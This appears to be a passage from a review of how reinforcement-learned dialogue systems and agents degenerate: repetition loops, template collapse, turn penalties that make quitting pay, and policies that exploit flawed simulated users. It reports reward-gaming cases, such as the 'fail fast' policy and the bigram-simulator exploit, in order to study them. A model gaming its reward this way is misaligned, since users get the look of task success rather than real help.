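The new chatbot also tended to end its turn with a question. When asked "How old are you?", it replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?", and when asked for its full name, it replied only "What's yours?". In a random sample of nine messages, four of its replies end in a question, compared with one of the mutual information model's. The likely cause is the ease-of-answering term, since a question usually gets a more definite reply than a statement does, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues report no training run without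 that term. Ending on a question is often polite, and the judges liked the conversations. It becomes degenerate only if the chatbot does it at nearly every turn or, as with "What's yours?", does it instead of answering.

At other times the chatbot abruptly started a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues attributed this to a trade-off between relevance and repetition in their reward. Suppose one candidate reply has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the agent's last turn and another, on a new subject, has 0.1. The reply on the new subject gains about 2.2 on information flow, or 0.55 after weighting. Coherence has twice the weight, so that reply still scores higher if it loses less than 1.1 on coherence. It would lose roughly that much if every word in it were a third as probable. Changing the weights to penalize abrupt topic changes more would also penalize repetition less.

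Later work did not settle whether the reward should favour or penalise similarity between an agent's consecutive turns. *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) trained a chatbot with a learned reward and ended practice conversations by almost the same rules as Li and colleagues (2016), with nine dull phrases and the same 80% overlap. It also aimed to keep the conversation moving forward. But its "consistent flow" term favours a turn that is more similar to the agent's previous turn than a random sentence would be, while the 2016 term favours a less similar one. Both preferences are sensible up to a point, but an exact copy would satisfy Khandelwal's condition perfectly, and a complete change of subject would satisfy Li and colleagues'.

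Li and colleagues wrote that a manually defined reward cannot cover everything that matters in an ideal conversation, so they did not think better weights would solve the problem. Ideally, they wrote, the system should receive real rewards from people.

### Why models loop without any reward

Likelihood training can produce loops by itself, and recent work on reasoning models explains how. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave several open models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared at least 20 times. With greedy search, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%.

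Another small model, trained to imitate a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in only 4%. A perfect imitation would have looped no more often than the larger model, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the small model learned. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

To see how such errors turn into loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a maze. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, and only one branch leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step goes forward along the correct route with a probability of 0.7 and returns to the start with a probability of 0.3. A network that cannot work out which branch is correct will divide the 0.7 among all five, which gives each branch 0.14. Greedy search then picks the return to the start, because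 0.3 is more than 0.14. When it reaches the junction again, it makes the same choice. In general, if the probability of returning is $p$ and the network cannot distinguish $n$ branches, the network goes back whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

"I don't know" scores highest by the same calculation. In a conversation, "See you later" could act like the return to the start of the maze, because it is easy to learn and can follow itself. In one version of the maze, the trained network reached the goal only 5.5% of the time with greedy search, while choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

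Networks also looped on an easier maze in which the training examples could take any branch. The network gave the branches nearly equal probabilities, but the branch it rated most probable at one visit to the junction was still the most probable at the next visit about 80% of the time. Greedy search kept taking the same wrong branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. With some randomness in the choice of branch, the same network reached it in about 99%.

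Once a loop has begun, each repetition can make another more likely. Pipis and colleagues added pure loops to the training examples for the first maze, at a rate of one in a thousand. This made little difference early in a walk, but as a loop continued, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Ordinary training text contains some passages that repeat themselves many times, and a language model could learn the same behaviour from them.

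### Remedies for repetition

The simplest remedy is to draw words at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0, which is greedy search, the network at the junction always returns to the start. The chance of returning is about 90% at 0.2 and 30% at 1, so before trying a branch the network would go back nine times on average at 0.2 and less than once at 1.

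*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposes nucleus sampling as a remedy. This method draws each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. This excludes the very improbable words that make random text incoherent. It works best before a loop is established, because once the next word in the loop has a probability above 95%, the set contains only that word.

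Randomness gets the network out of the loop but doesn't teach it which branch is right. On a version of the maze whose training examples included some wrong turns, the network needed an average of 67 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner needed 25. Pipis and colleagues also saw this pattern in real models. The small models stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher, which is why they call temperature a stopgap.

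Other remedies change the training. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ whenever the network gives probability $p$ to an unwanted repetition. The penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99, so it is largest when the network is most likely to repeat itself. Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples instead. In the maze with free choice of branches, they made the examples slightly favour branches not yet tried. Under greedy search, the network then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal.

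In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) tackled repetition in a chatbot that asked people to donate to a children's charity. Unlike the 2016 reward, their rule compares a candidate reply with every earlier sentence in the conversation. It rejects the candidate if at least half of the different words in the two sentences combined appear in both. This would break the name-and-age loop, but it would also stop an agent from politely returning the question. "Twelve. What's your name?" shares three of its four words with "What's your name?", so the rule would reject it.

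Shi and colleagues used the rule both as part of a reinforcement learning reward and as a filter on the finished chatbot's candidate replies. They also trained a program to choose among the replies that passed, using ten conversations in which one expert had spent three hours marking the acceptable replies. Groups of 50 people then talked to each version and rated how well it avoided repetition, out of 5.

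| Version | Rating for avoiding repetition |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.17 |
| With the filter | 3.25 |
| With the filter and the learned selector | 3.78 |
| With the filter, the selector and reinforcement learning | 3.50 |

The filter alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from three hours of human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning did not add to that improvement, even though its reward explicitly penalised repetition, but it raised ratings for consistency and persuasiveness. With groups of 50, the drop from 3.78 to 3.50 may be chance, but these results don't support the idea that a repetition penalty needs reinforcement learning to work.

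### Loops after reinforcement learning in current agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for tasks with many steps, and some of those models become repetitive. A small amount of this training may not affect repetition. Pipis and colleagues compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, one with light reinforcement learning and one without, and found about the same amount of looping in both. The looping was present before reinforcement learning, as it was in the 2016 baseline.

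More training can create repetition. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models, most of them with half a billion parameters, on simple games and a simulated online shop. In one game, the model chooses between two gambling machines called Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives 0.15 points, while Dragon gives 1 point a quarter of the time, so Dragon is better on average. Before training, the model speculated in various ways about what the two names might mean. After 150 rounds of training, it was writing near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon". The average length of its reasoning fell from 66 tokens to about 18 over 200 rounds.

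Repeating a set phrase does little harm when Dragon is always the right choice, but in several of the games the models' performance later collapsed as well. Wang and colleagues call this pattern an "echo trap" and suspect that training amplified shortcuts the models already had. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, an early warning sign appeared around round 40, when different attempts at the same problem began to earn nearly identical rewards. The average reward collapsed around round 90.

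This collapse has a different cause from the name-and-age loop. The collapsed models scored worse on their own reward, so the fault lies in the optimisation. The remedy supports this conclusion, because Wang and colleagues kept the games and their scoring but trained only on the problems where a model's attempts had earned the most varied rewards. In the frozen lake game, with one common training method, discarding the half of the problems with less varied rewards prevented the collapse entirely.

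Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, explain why varied rewards matter. If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, none is above or below the baseline, so policy gradient learns nothing from the task reward. But the training objective usually also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, which keep changing the policy whatever the rewards are. When the researchers sorted problems into six groups by variation in reward, the effect of the task reward increased with the variation, while the effect of the other two terms stayed the same.

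They call the result template collapse: the reasoning varies in its wording but has little to do with the problem. The usual check measures how much a model's answers to one problem differ from each other, so it cannot detect this. They instead measured the mutual information between problem and reasoning, the same quantity Li and colleagues used against generic replies in 2015. One version of the test tries to identify which of 64 problems a piece of reasoning came from. With pure templates, it would be right only once in 64 tries. It is not obvious why a KL penalty should lead to templates, since it pulls the policy towards the original model, which did respond to the problem. The better evidence is that removing problems with little variation in reward improved both performance and the link between reasoning and problem, in tasks from mathematics to web navigation.

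The most similar earlier case is the cinema system that never made a booking. In both cases, the rewards differed little from one attempt to another, and something other than the task shaped the policy.

A coding agent in *EvoTrainer* (2026) is a closer parallel to the 2016 chatbot. During training, its score on a validation test rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, while its average number of turns per task rose from about 36 to 76. The number of attempts that a filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194, including some that failed after more than 60 turns. A reward for correctness alone gives a failed attempt zero points whether it lasts 10 turns or 100, so it does not discourage long loops that end in failure. The developers found the problem by examining the agent's behaviour and discarded that version even though its score was still rising.

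These agents learned from hand-written rewards rather than human preferences, so their loops are not direct evidence about RLHF. A person reading a reply can see that it repeats itself, but only if the repetition is in the text they read.

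## Success bonuses and turn penalties in task-oriented systems

Task-oriented systems had simpler rewards than chatbots because a program can easily check whether a system booked the right ticket, whereas nobody has a formula for good conversation. According to Kwan and colleagues, most designers gave a large bonus for success, a large penalty for failure and a small penalty for every turn, to keep conversations short. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) write in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* that designers mostly relied on experience and intuition to define the reward.

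This kind of reward depends only on the outcome and the number of turns, so a pointless question is penalised as much as a useful one, and the order of the conversation doesn't matter. Peng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to book a flight and a hotel for the same trip. In one conversation they print, the system brought up the return flight, then a hotel, then the outbound flight. It made the booking, so the conversation was a full success under this reward. Peng and colleagues say that such jumping between topics annoyed users and was a main reason other conversations failed.

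### When giving up pays

Suppose a system gets 20 points for success, nothing for failure, and loses 1 point for every turn. If it hangs up after one turn, it scores −1. If it tries for ten turns and succeeds with probability $p$, it scores $20p - 10$ on average, so trying is better only if $p$ is above 45%.

An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so when each turn is penalised, its shortest conversations earn the highest reward. Training then makes short conversations more likely, which leaves fewer long ones in which the system might succeed by chance.

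A penalty for failure makes giving up less attractive, because a system that hangs up has failed too. If success earns $S$ points, failure costs $F$ and an attempt takes $n$ turns, trying is better when

$$p > \frac{n-1}{S+F}$$

With the cinema system's rewards of 40 for success and −10 for failure, a ten-turn attempt is worth making if it has more than an 18% chance of success.

Peng and colleagues used a reward of 120 for success, −60 for failure and −1 per turn. They write that an agent trained on its own early conversations, few of which succeeded, easily learned a policy that "failed fast" by ending the conversation immediately to avoid the turn penalties. They don't report how often this happened.

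Giving up was a bad policy even under this reward. It scores about −60, while a hand-written program that succeeded in only 32% of conversations averaged −24, so the fault was in the optimisation. The reward can also cause this behaviour. If no policy could succeed more than 45% of the time in the first example, giving up would be the best policy, and better training would only lead to it sooner.

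Discounting can remove the incentive to give up. In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) trained a bus information system with 20 points for success, −10 for failure, −1 for each turn before the end and a discount factor of 0.9. Failing immediately scores −10, and failing one turn later scores $-1 + 0.9 \times (-10)$, which is also −10. The system therefore gained nothing by failing early, and any chance of success made it worth continuing. With a discount factor of 0.95, failing one turn later would score −10.5, and the incentive to give up would return.

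### Seeding the memory with successes

Exploring at random rarely solves the problem. Suppose a cinema booking needs five particular acts, in any order, and the system has only five turns. Choosing at random among the 39 available acts at each turn would produce a booking about once in 750,000 conversations. Real bookings allow more turns and more ways to succeed, but the example illustrates why thousands of random conversations could all fail.

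Lipton and colleagues seeded the learner's memory with rule-based conversations, a remedy they distinguish from imitation. The examples only have to show the learner that a large reward exists, and it can then find better ways to reach it. With 1,000 seeded conversations instead of 100, the system learned quickly but ended up performing worse. They suggested that future systems might discard the seeded conversations once performance was good enough.

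Peng and colleagues similarly started with 100 rule-based conversations and emptied the memory only when the new system succeeded at least as often as the rule-based program. *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (2017) used the same threshold because the early policy was too weak to produce useful experience. *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (2018) took the seeding method directly from Lipton and colleagues and used 50 conversations.

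Another approach is to train the system to imitate a few good conversations before reinforcement learning begins. In *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (2016), starting with one to ten example conversations made learning faster on average and the results less variable.

### The cost of asking twice

The turn penalty only weakly discourages pointless questions. Shi and Yu print a simulated conversation in which the system asks when the user wants to travel, gets an answer and immediately asks again. The user protests, "You already knew that!" The system then asks for the destination and reports that it found no matching bus, which counts as a success. The system earns 17 points, 20 for the success minus 3 for the questions. Without the repeated question, it would have earned 18. With discounting, the totals are 11.9 and 14.3, a somewhat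 wider gap, because the repetition also delays the bonus.

The best policy for this reward would not repeat a question that the user had clearly answered. But when a system is unsure, asking again adds only a small penalty and can prevent a much larger loss. The difference between success and failure is 30 points, so, ignoring discounting, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 30. The table shows the same calculation for the other two systems, along with the calculation for giving up.

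| System | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed for a ten-turn attempt | Gain in that chance needed for one more question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus information | 20 | −10 | 30% | 3.3% |
| Cinema tickets | 40 | −10 | 18% | 2% |
| Flight and hotel | 120 | −60 | 5% | 0.6% |

Both thresholds fall as the bonus rises. Raising the bonus to stop a system from giving up therefore also makes it more likely to pester the user.

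Some of these extra questions are useful. In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced errors into a cinema system's understanding of the user. The trained system learned to confirm details with the user, which made conversations slightly longer. With an error rate of 20%, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 12% for a rule-based program. The turn penalty is the same for a confirmation like this as for a question that the user has already answered clearly.

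Shi and Yu wanted the reward to reflect the user's annoyance. They trained a classifier on 50 recorded conversations to estimate the probabilities that the user felt negative, neutral or positive. In the simulations it relied on signs such as interruptions and repeated questions. When there were signs to go by, the usual −1 for a turn became

$$-5P_{\text{neg}} - P_{\text{neu}} + 10P_{\text{pos}}$$

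A simulated user has no feelings, so the program took these signs from a similar point in a real conversation. It found a match for only 36% of turns. One version filled the gaps with signs from randomly chosen turns. Another deducted 2.5 points for a repeated question in those gaps and 1 point for any other turn, and a third also deducted a point for each interruption.

| Reward | Success rate in simulation |
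|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, with random samples in the gaps | 93.8% |
| Sentiment and repetition penalty | 94.1% |
| Sentiment, repetition and interruption penalties | 94.3% |

All three new rewards also shortened conversations. But the version with random samples, where much of the "sentiment" was unrelated to the conversation, achieved most of the gain in success. Perhaps the new rewards worked partly by increasing the average penalty per turn. Shi and Yu also don't report how often the systems repeated questions, so we can't tell how much the repetition penalty reduced this behaviour.

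Raising the repetition penalty to 5 made little difference, but raising it to 10 greatly lowered the success rate. Shi and Yu think the large penalty made the system give less weight to the real sentiment data. The system also sometimes had to repeat itself, because the simulated user gave a garbled response 10% of the time.

### Putting a price on questions

In some tasks, asking a question nearly always helps, so the reward has to include a penalty for asking. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a program to answer a teacher's questions about films. Before answering, the program could ask one question, for example to check what a misspelled question meant or to request an answer missing from its database. A program rewarded only for correct answers would learn to ask every time, and Li and colleagues expected real users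 to find that tiresome.

They gave the program 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and charged it a price $c$, between 0 and 2, for asking. Suppose the program is right with probability $a$ if it answers immediately and $b$ if it asks first. Asking is better when $2b - 1 - c$ is greater than $2a - 1$, or

$$b - a > \frac{c}{2}$$

When the penalty for asking a question is 2, asking never increases the total reward. Separate tests without reinforcement learning suggest roughly when the program should stop asking at lower penalties. Checking the meaning of misspelled questions raised accuracy from 74% to 81%, so it would increase the total reward if the penalty were below about 0.13. Requesting a missing answer raised accuracy from under 1% to 89%, so it would do so at penalties up to about 1.75.

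In the reinforcement learning experiments, poorly informed programs always asked questions when the penalty for asking was low, and kept asking at penalties that made better-informed programs stop. As the penalty rose, they asked less and their accuracy fell. The penalty represents the user's patience, but Li and colleagues tried a range of values and did not measure how patient users are. If the penalty is too low, constant questioning is the highest-scoring policy, so the fault is in the reward and better training cannot fix it.

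### Rewards for individual turns

A bonus at the end of a conversation does not show which turns deserved it. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (2022) points out that a policy may begin well and fail later, so its good early turns count as failures. To address this, the paper stores only successful responses for reuse.

Designers can also reward each turn, but this may change which policy is best. El Asri and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that one kind of addition is safe. Give each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the number of slots filled, and for every move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ add

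$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose there is no discounting and $\Phi$ is zero once the conversation has ended. Filling a slot then earns a point immediately and asking for it again earns nothing, but the system gives back all its points at the end. Over a whole conversation the additions come to the same total whatever the system does, so it cannot profit by going round in circles.

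Such additions to the reward, known as reward shaping, can help a system that never finds a success, but they leave the best policy unchanged, so they can't help if that policy is bad. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) distinguishes shaping from altering the reward itself. Shi and Yu altered the reward because they wanted a system that would sometimes choose differently.

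Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, compared turn-level rewards with a success bonus and a small turn penalty. Under the turn-level reward, the system gained points for requesting a slot for the first time, finding a suitable place such as a hotel, or correctly answering the user's questions, and lost points for any other turn. They trained either the system alone or the system together with the network that played the user, and then had the system and the user network hold 1,000 conversations.

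| Training | Suitable place found | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| System alone, success reward | 81.4% | 70.7% |
| System alone, turn-level reward | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| System and user, success reward | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| System and user, turn-level reward | 86.5% | 73.0% |

Both rewards improved task completion by at least 12 points. The choice between them mattered much less, and when only the system was trained, the turn-level reward did no better. Its advantage was clearer in finding a suitable place, which it rewarded directly. Tseng and colleagues also note that both agents learned during reinforcement learning not to repeat information, and that their conversations then ran more smoothly and without loops.

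The turn-level reward may also have a loophole. It gives points for any new question, whether or not the user cares about that detail, so a system could in principle collect points by asking about each of the 39 slots in the data, which covered seven domains.

Peng and colleagues rewarded their system for completing each part of the trip. Its success rate with one type of simulated user rose from 44% to 63%, and it switched between flight and hotel less often. They also split the policy into one level that chose the part of the trip and another that carried it out, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. *Rewarding What Matters* (2024) still names rare and delayed rewards as an obstacle, and gives rewards step by step while the system generates its output.

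### Agents trained on long tasks

Developers now train language models on long tasks with a reward for success, and similar problems arise when success is rare. *RAGEN-2* explained in 2026 that a model learns nothing from the task reward if all its attempts at a problem fail. Seeding may be less necessary than it was for the cinema system, because these models have learned from text and example answers before reinforcement learning begins. But they can still fail every attempt at a hard enough problem.

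The old incentive to give up can return only if developers penalize turns, because otherwise an agent never gains by stopping early. By the end of its training, the coding agent in *EvoTrainer*, also from 2026, averaged about 76 turns per task and solved about a third of its validation tasks. Suppose success earned 1 point and developers deducted 0.01 points per turn to discourage loops. A 76-turn attempt would incur 0.75 points more in penalties than stopping after one turn, so it would be worth making only if the chance of success exceeded 75%. With a one-in-three chance, it would be worth making only if the penalty were below about 0.0044 points per turn.

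A turn penalty also gives failed attempts different rewards depending on their length. If ten attempts at a problem all failed, the shortest would score highest, so training would make quick failure more likely, as it did for Peng and colleagues. This prediction follows from the policy gradient formula, but neither 2026 paper reports it as a result. The remedy in *RAGEN-2*, discarding problems on which all attempts earn similar rewards, should help if developers compare the rewards before subtracting the turn penalty.

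The penalty for asking questions matters again when an agent can consult its user. A reward for success alone encourages asking whenever the answer might help, even slightly. If the agent has nobody to ask and a wrong answer is penalised no more than admitting ignorance, the same reward encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025.

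## Policies that exploited simulated users

If a simulated user tolerated behaviour that people would not, a booking system's policy could learn that behaviour and still score well. Researchers demonstrated this clearly in 2005, before neural networks became dominant in the field. Developers now use language models to simulate users when training and testing assistants, and measurements from 2026 showed some of the same problems.

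### How a program plays the user

*The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) describes the usual agenda-based simulator in detail. The simulator pursues a random goal made up of constraints on what the user is looking for, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests for information about it, such as its name, address and phone number.

The simulator turns each constraint into a pending statement and each request into a pending question. It stacks these in an agenda, with a goodbye at the bottom. To take a turn, it removes one or more of these acts from the top. If it removes two, its first turn might be "I'm looking for a bar that serves beer."

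After the system replies, the simulator can add ("push") new acts to the top of its stack. If the system asks about price, the simulator pushes an answer, which may be that any price will do. If the system recommends a bar in the wrong area, the simulator pushes a correction. It also deletes acts that no longer matter, such as a question the system has already answered. Everything further down the stack stays in place, so the simulator returns to what it was doing after an interruption, even if an untrained policy is choosing the system's acts at random.

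A designer can write the rules for pushing and popping agenda items by hand. Schatzmann and Young also estimated the rules' probabilities from 160 recorded conversations with 40 people. A recording does not show the speaker's agenda, so their method tracks many possible agendas and gives more weight to those that fit what the person said. This simulated user never relaxes a constraint, whereas a person who hears that there is no cheap hotel by the river might settle for a more expensive one.

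Data-driven simulators learn people's responses from recordings, often without any agenda. The simplest is the bigram model, which counts how often each user response followed each system act and responds with the same frequencies. It has no goal, so it may ask for London in one turn and Paris in the next. The Levin model allows only sensible responses. When the system asks for a detail, the model uses one probability for whether the user provides it and others for how many extra details the user adds. The Pietquin model adds a simple goal and memory. Later simulators used neural networks to produce the user's next turn from the whole conversation.

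### Three simulators and a flight booking

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested how much a policy depends on the simulator it trains with. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin user models to the same 697 conversations, in which 97 people booked flights, and sometimes hotels and cars, with four hand-built systems. They then trained one policy on each model.

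The policy had to obtain and confirm four slots: the departure city, the destination, the date and the time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which makes $3^4 = 81$ states. At each turn, the system could ask for each slot, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing, or leave it out, giving $4^4 = 256$ combinations. Schatzmann and colleagues replaced the empty turn, which left out all four slots, with hanging up, so there were still 256 actions.

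Fixed rules blocked pointless actions, such as asking for information the user had already given. The policy only had to learn when and how to confirm, and how many slots to deal with at once.

The system earned 20 points for a completed booking and lost 1 point for each action it took. Each policy trained for 100,000 rounds. Training for ten times as long did not change the policies, so failed optimisation is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

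To compare the policies with the hand-built systems, Schatzmann and colleagues gave 25 points for each slot filled and 25 for each slot confirmed, and deducted 1 for every system action. A perfect conversation would score just under 200. The policy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model, while the best hand-built system had scored 108.2 with real people. The other two policies scored even higher with their own simulators. Researchers at the time normally tested a policy only on the simulator it had trained with, and by that standard all three policies had beaten the hand-built systems.

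Schatzmann and colleagues then tested each policy on the other simulators. All three policies scored about the same when tested on the bigram model. On the Pietquin model, the bigram-trained policy scored 62.9, far below the best hand-built system.

### Confirming without asking

The bigram-trained policy failed because in many states it did nothing but confirm slots implicitly. For example, it might mention that the user was flying to London and then wait. People often don't respond to such a remark, especially when it is correct.

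In the recordings, users often responded to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, presumably because those turns usually also asked a question. The bigram model learned that a response tends to follow an implicit confirmation, but it could not learn that a confirmation without a question might not prompt one. It therefore kept responding to such confirmations, and the policy kept making progress. The Levin and Pietquin models were much less likely to respond, so the policy could spend several turns confirming details without getting an answer.

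The policy's score fell by 67 points between the two simulators. A wasted turn loses only 1 point, so many conversations must have either run for dozens of extra turns or ended with slots unfilled or unconfirmed. The behaviour is degenerate and clearly came from the simulator used in training, because it worked with that simulator and failed with the others under the same scoring.

### Asking for everything at once

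All three policies also opened by asking for all four slots at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state. The hand-built systems requested between 24% and 43%. Every turn carried a penalty, so a policy lost the least reward by filling all four slots with one question. None of the three user models made the simulated user less likely to answer when asked many questions at once.

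Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be less cooperative than the simulated users. Some would hang up, and others would misunderstand or give long answers that the speech recogniser got wrong. The researchers did not test the policies on people. Their prediction depends partly on the technology of 2005, because a modern system would have little trouble with "London to Paris on Friday morning".

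Testing the policies on other simulators did not expose this behaviour, because all three simulators had the same flaw. When a behaviour scores well with every available simulator, the cause may be something the simulators have in common, even if the reward appears to be at fault. Schatzmann and colleagues found the problem by examining the policies' behaviour and comparing it with that of systems people had used.

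They also proposed a check that uses only recordings of real people. They measured how closely each recorded conversation followed the choices a learned policy would have made, and whether closer matches scored higher. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the bigram-trained one, though the last could be due to chance. The ranking is the same as in the simulations. But the check provides little evidence about the four-part question, because none of the recorded systems used a similar strategy.

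### Predictions tested on people

Schatzmann and Young later tested policies on people, in a tourist information system. They trained one policy on a simulator with hand-written rules and another on the agenda-based simulator they had fitted to recordings. A successful conversation earned 100 points, minus 1 for each turn. 36 people held 216 conversations with these two policies and a third trained with simulated recognition errors.

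When there were few recognition errors, conversations with people scored about 80, whereas the hand-written simulator had predicted about 95 and the fitted one less than 60. The fitted simulator's prediction was further off, but it produced the better policy, which scored 83 with people, compared with 72 for the policy trained with the hand-written simulator. Users thought they had completed their task in 97% of conversations with the better policy and 83% with the other. Evidently, a simulator that is harder to deal with than real people can train a better policy than one that is too easy.

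Making the simulator harder did not always help. In simulation, training with recognition errors improved policies by more than 10 points when error rates were high. With real users, the policy trained this way generally did slightly worse than the one trained on the same simulator without errors, even though the real error rate was close to the simulated one. Recognition errors disrupted real conversations much less than simulated ones.

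### Six simulators and their policies

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, repeated the comparison with newer methods. Their systems helped users find a restaurant and book a table. Three of their six simulators followed an agenda with hand-written rules, and the other three learned how to behave from human conversations. To produce sentences, some simulators filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that people had written, and some generated text with a neural network.

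Shi and colleagues trained one policy on each simulator, then tested each policy in 200 conversations with each simulator. They also recruited 100 people to try each policy. The table gives success rates in percent, with policies in columns and the simulators or people they were tested with in rows. In the last row, a partly solved problem counts as half.

| User | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, generated |
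|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Rules, retrieved | 54.0 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Rules, generated | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Learned, templates | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 73.0 |
| Learned, retrieved | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 63.0 |
| Learned, generated | 77.0 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
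| Average of the six | 82.0 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 61.6 | 57.3 | 46.1 |
| People | 81.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 60.7 |

The first policy succeeded 97.5% of the time with the template simulator it was trained on, and 54% of the time with a retrieval simulator that followed the same rules but used sentences written by people. The template simulator had a vocabulary of 180 words and the retrieval simulator had 383, so the policy had trained on much less varied language.

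The policy in the fourth column scored 99% with its own simulator but 30.5% with a rule-based one. Both simulators used templates, so this time the difference was in what the users did. Shi and colleagues traced it to a single user act, asking whether there was anything else, such as another restaurant. The rule-based simulators did this often, but the learned simulators rarely did, because they had picked up the main patterns in the human conversations and missed many of the less common ones.

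Success with the training simulator poorly predicted success with people. Excluding the last policy, which did badly everywhere, the policy with the lowest score on its own simulator did best with people. The average over six simulators also ranked that policy first, but it greatly underestimated some of the others. The fifth policy averaged 57.3% with simulators but solved 82.3% of people's problems, about as many as the first policy. Three of the six simulators were rule-based and often asked for something else, so the average in effect counted the same weakness three times.

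### Exploitation and lack of coverage

The policies of 2005 and 2019 failed for different reasons. The 2005 policy, trained on a bigram simulator, exploited it by learning behaviour that worked only because the simulator was unrealistic. The 2019 policies, trained on learned simulators, lacked coverage: they had never learned to handle a request that their simulators seldom made. Lack of coverage causes the same drop in a cross-model test as exploitation, but the policy may behave well until a user says something unfamiliar.

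Identifying degenerate behaviour requires distinguishing policies that exploit their simulator from those that lack coverage. A policy that exploits its simulator has learned a flawed behaviour that will appear in ordinary conversations, and more training can strengthen it. A policy that lacks coverage has not yet encountered certain kinds of user. More varied training should help in both cases, but exploitation also requires finding the flaw in the simulator, or the policy may keep the behaviour.

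*User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Gür, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the 2019 results. The researchers took a cinema-ticket booking system trained by imitation, trained a copy of it further by reinforcement learning, and tested both on five neural simulators. The reinforcement-learned policy got every detail of the booking right in 94% to 96% of conversations with every simulator. The imitation-trained policy did so in 76% to 92%, depending on the simulator, and its conversations were longer.

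This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a policy brittle, but the five simulators used for testing were less varied than they appear. All five had learned from conversations in which an agenda-based simulator played the user, and the reinforcement-learned policy had trained with the same kind of simulator. The experiment also did not test the policies with people.

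The results are also compatible with those of Shi and colleagues. In their table, policies trained on rule-based simulators succeeded in 91% of conversations with learned simulators, on average, while policies trained on learned simulators succeeded in only 26% with rule-based ones. Gür and colleagues tested only transfer from rule-based to learned simulators, the direction that worked well.

### Better tests and better simulators

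Cross-model evaluation, which tests a policy on simulators it wasn't trained with, is easy to do and would have exposed the worst policy of 2005. It works best when the simulators have different origins, because those built from the same data or assumptions can share a flaw. Even then, a good average score doesn't establish that people will be satisfied.

Researchers have also tried to make simulators more realistic by training neural networks on human conversations. These simulators need no hand-written rules, but they have the problems of likelihood training. Of the six simulators compared in 2019, the rule-based one with generated sentences had the smallest vocabulary, 159 words, because its network kept choosing the most frequent words. Gür and colleagues noted that their basic neural simulator always gave the same response to the same conversation, so they added a random input to vary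 its responses.

Choosing a simulator by how human it seems is unreliable. Shi and colleagues asked ten volunteers to read simulated conversations and rate the simulators. The learned simulator with templates got the highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, but people who used the policy trained with it were more satisfied with all but one of the other policies. The simulator that produced the most successful policy was rated 3.74.

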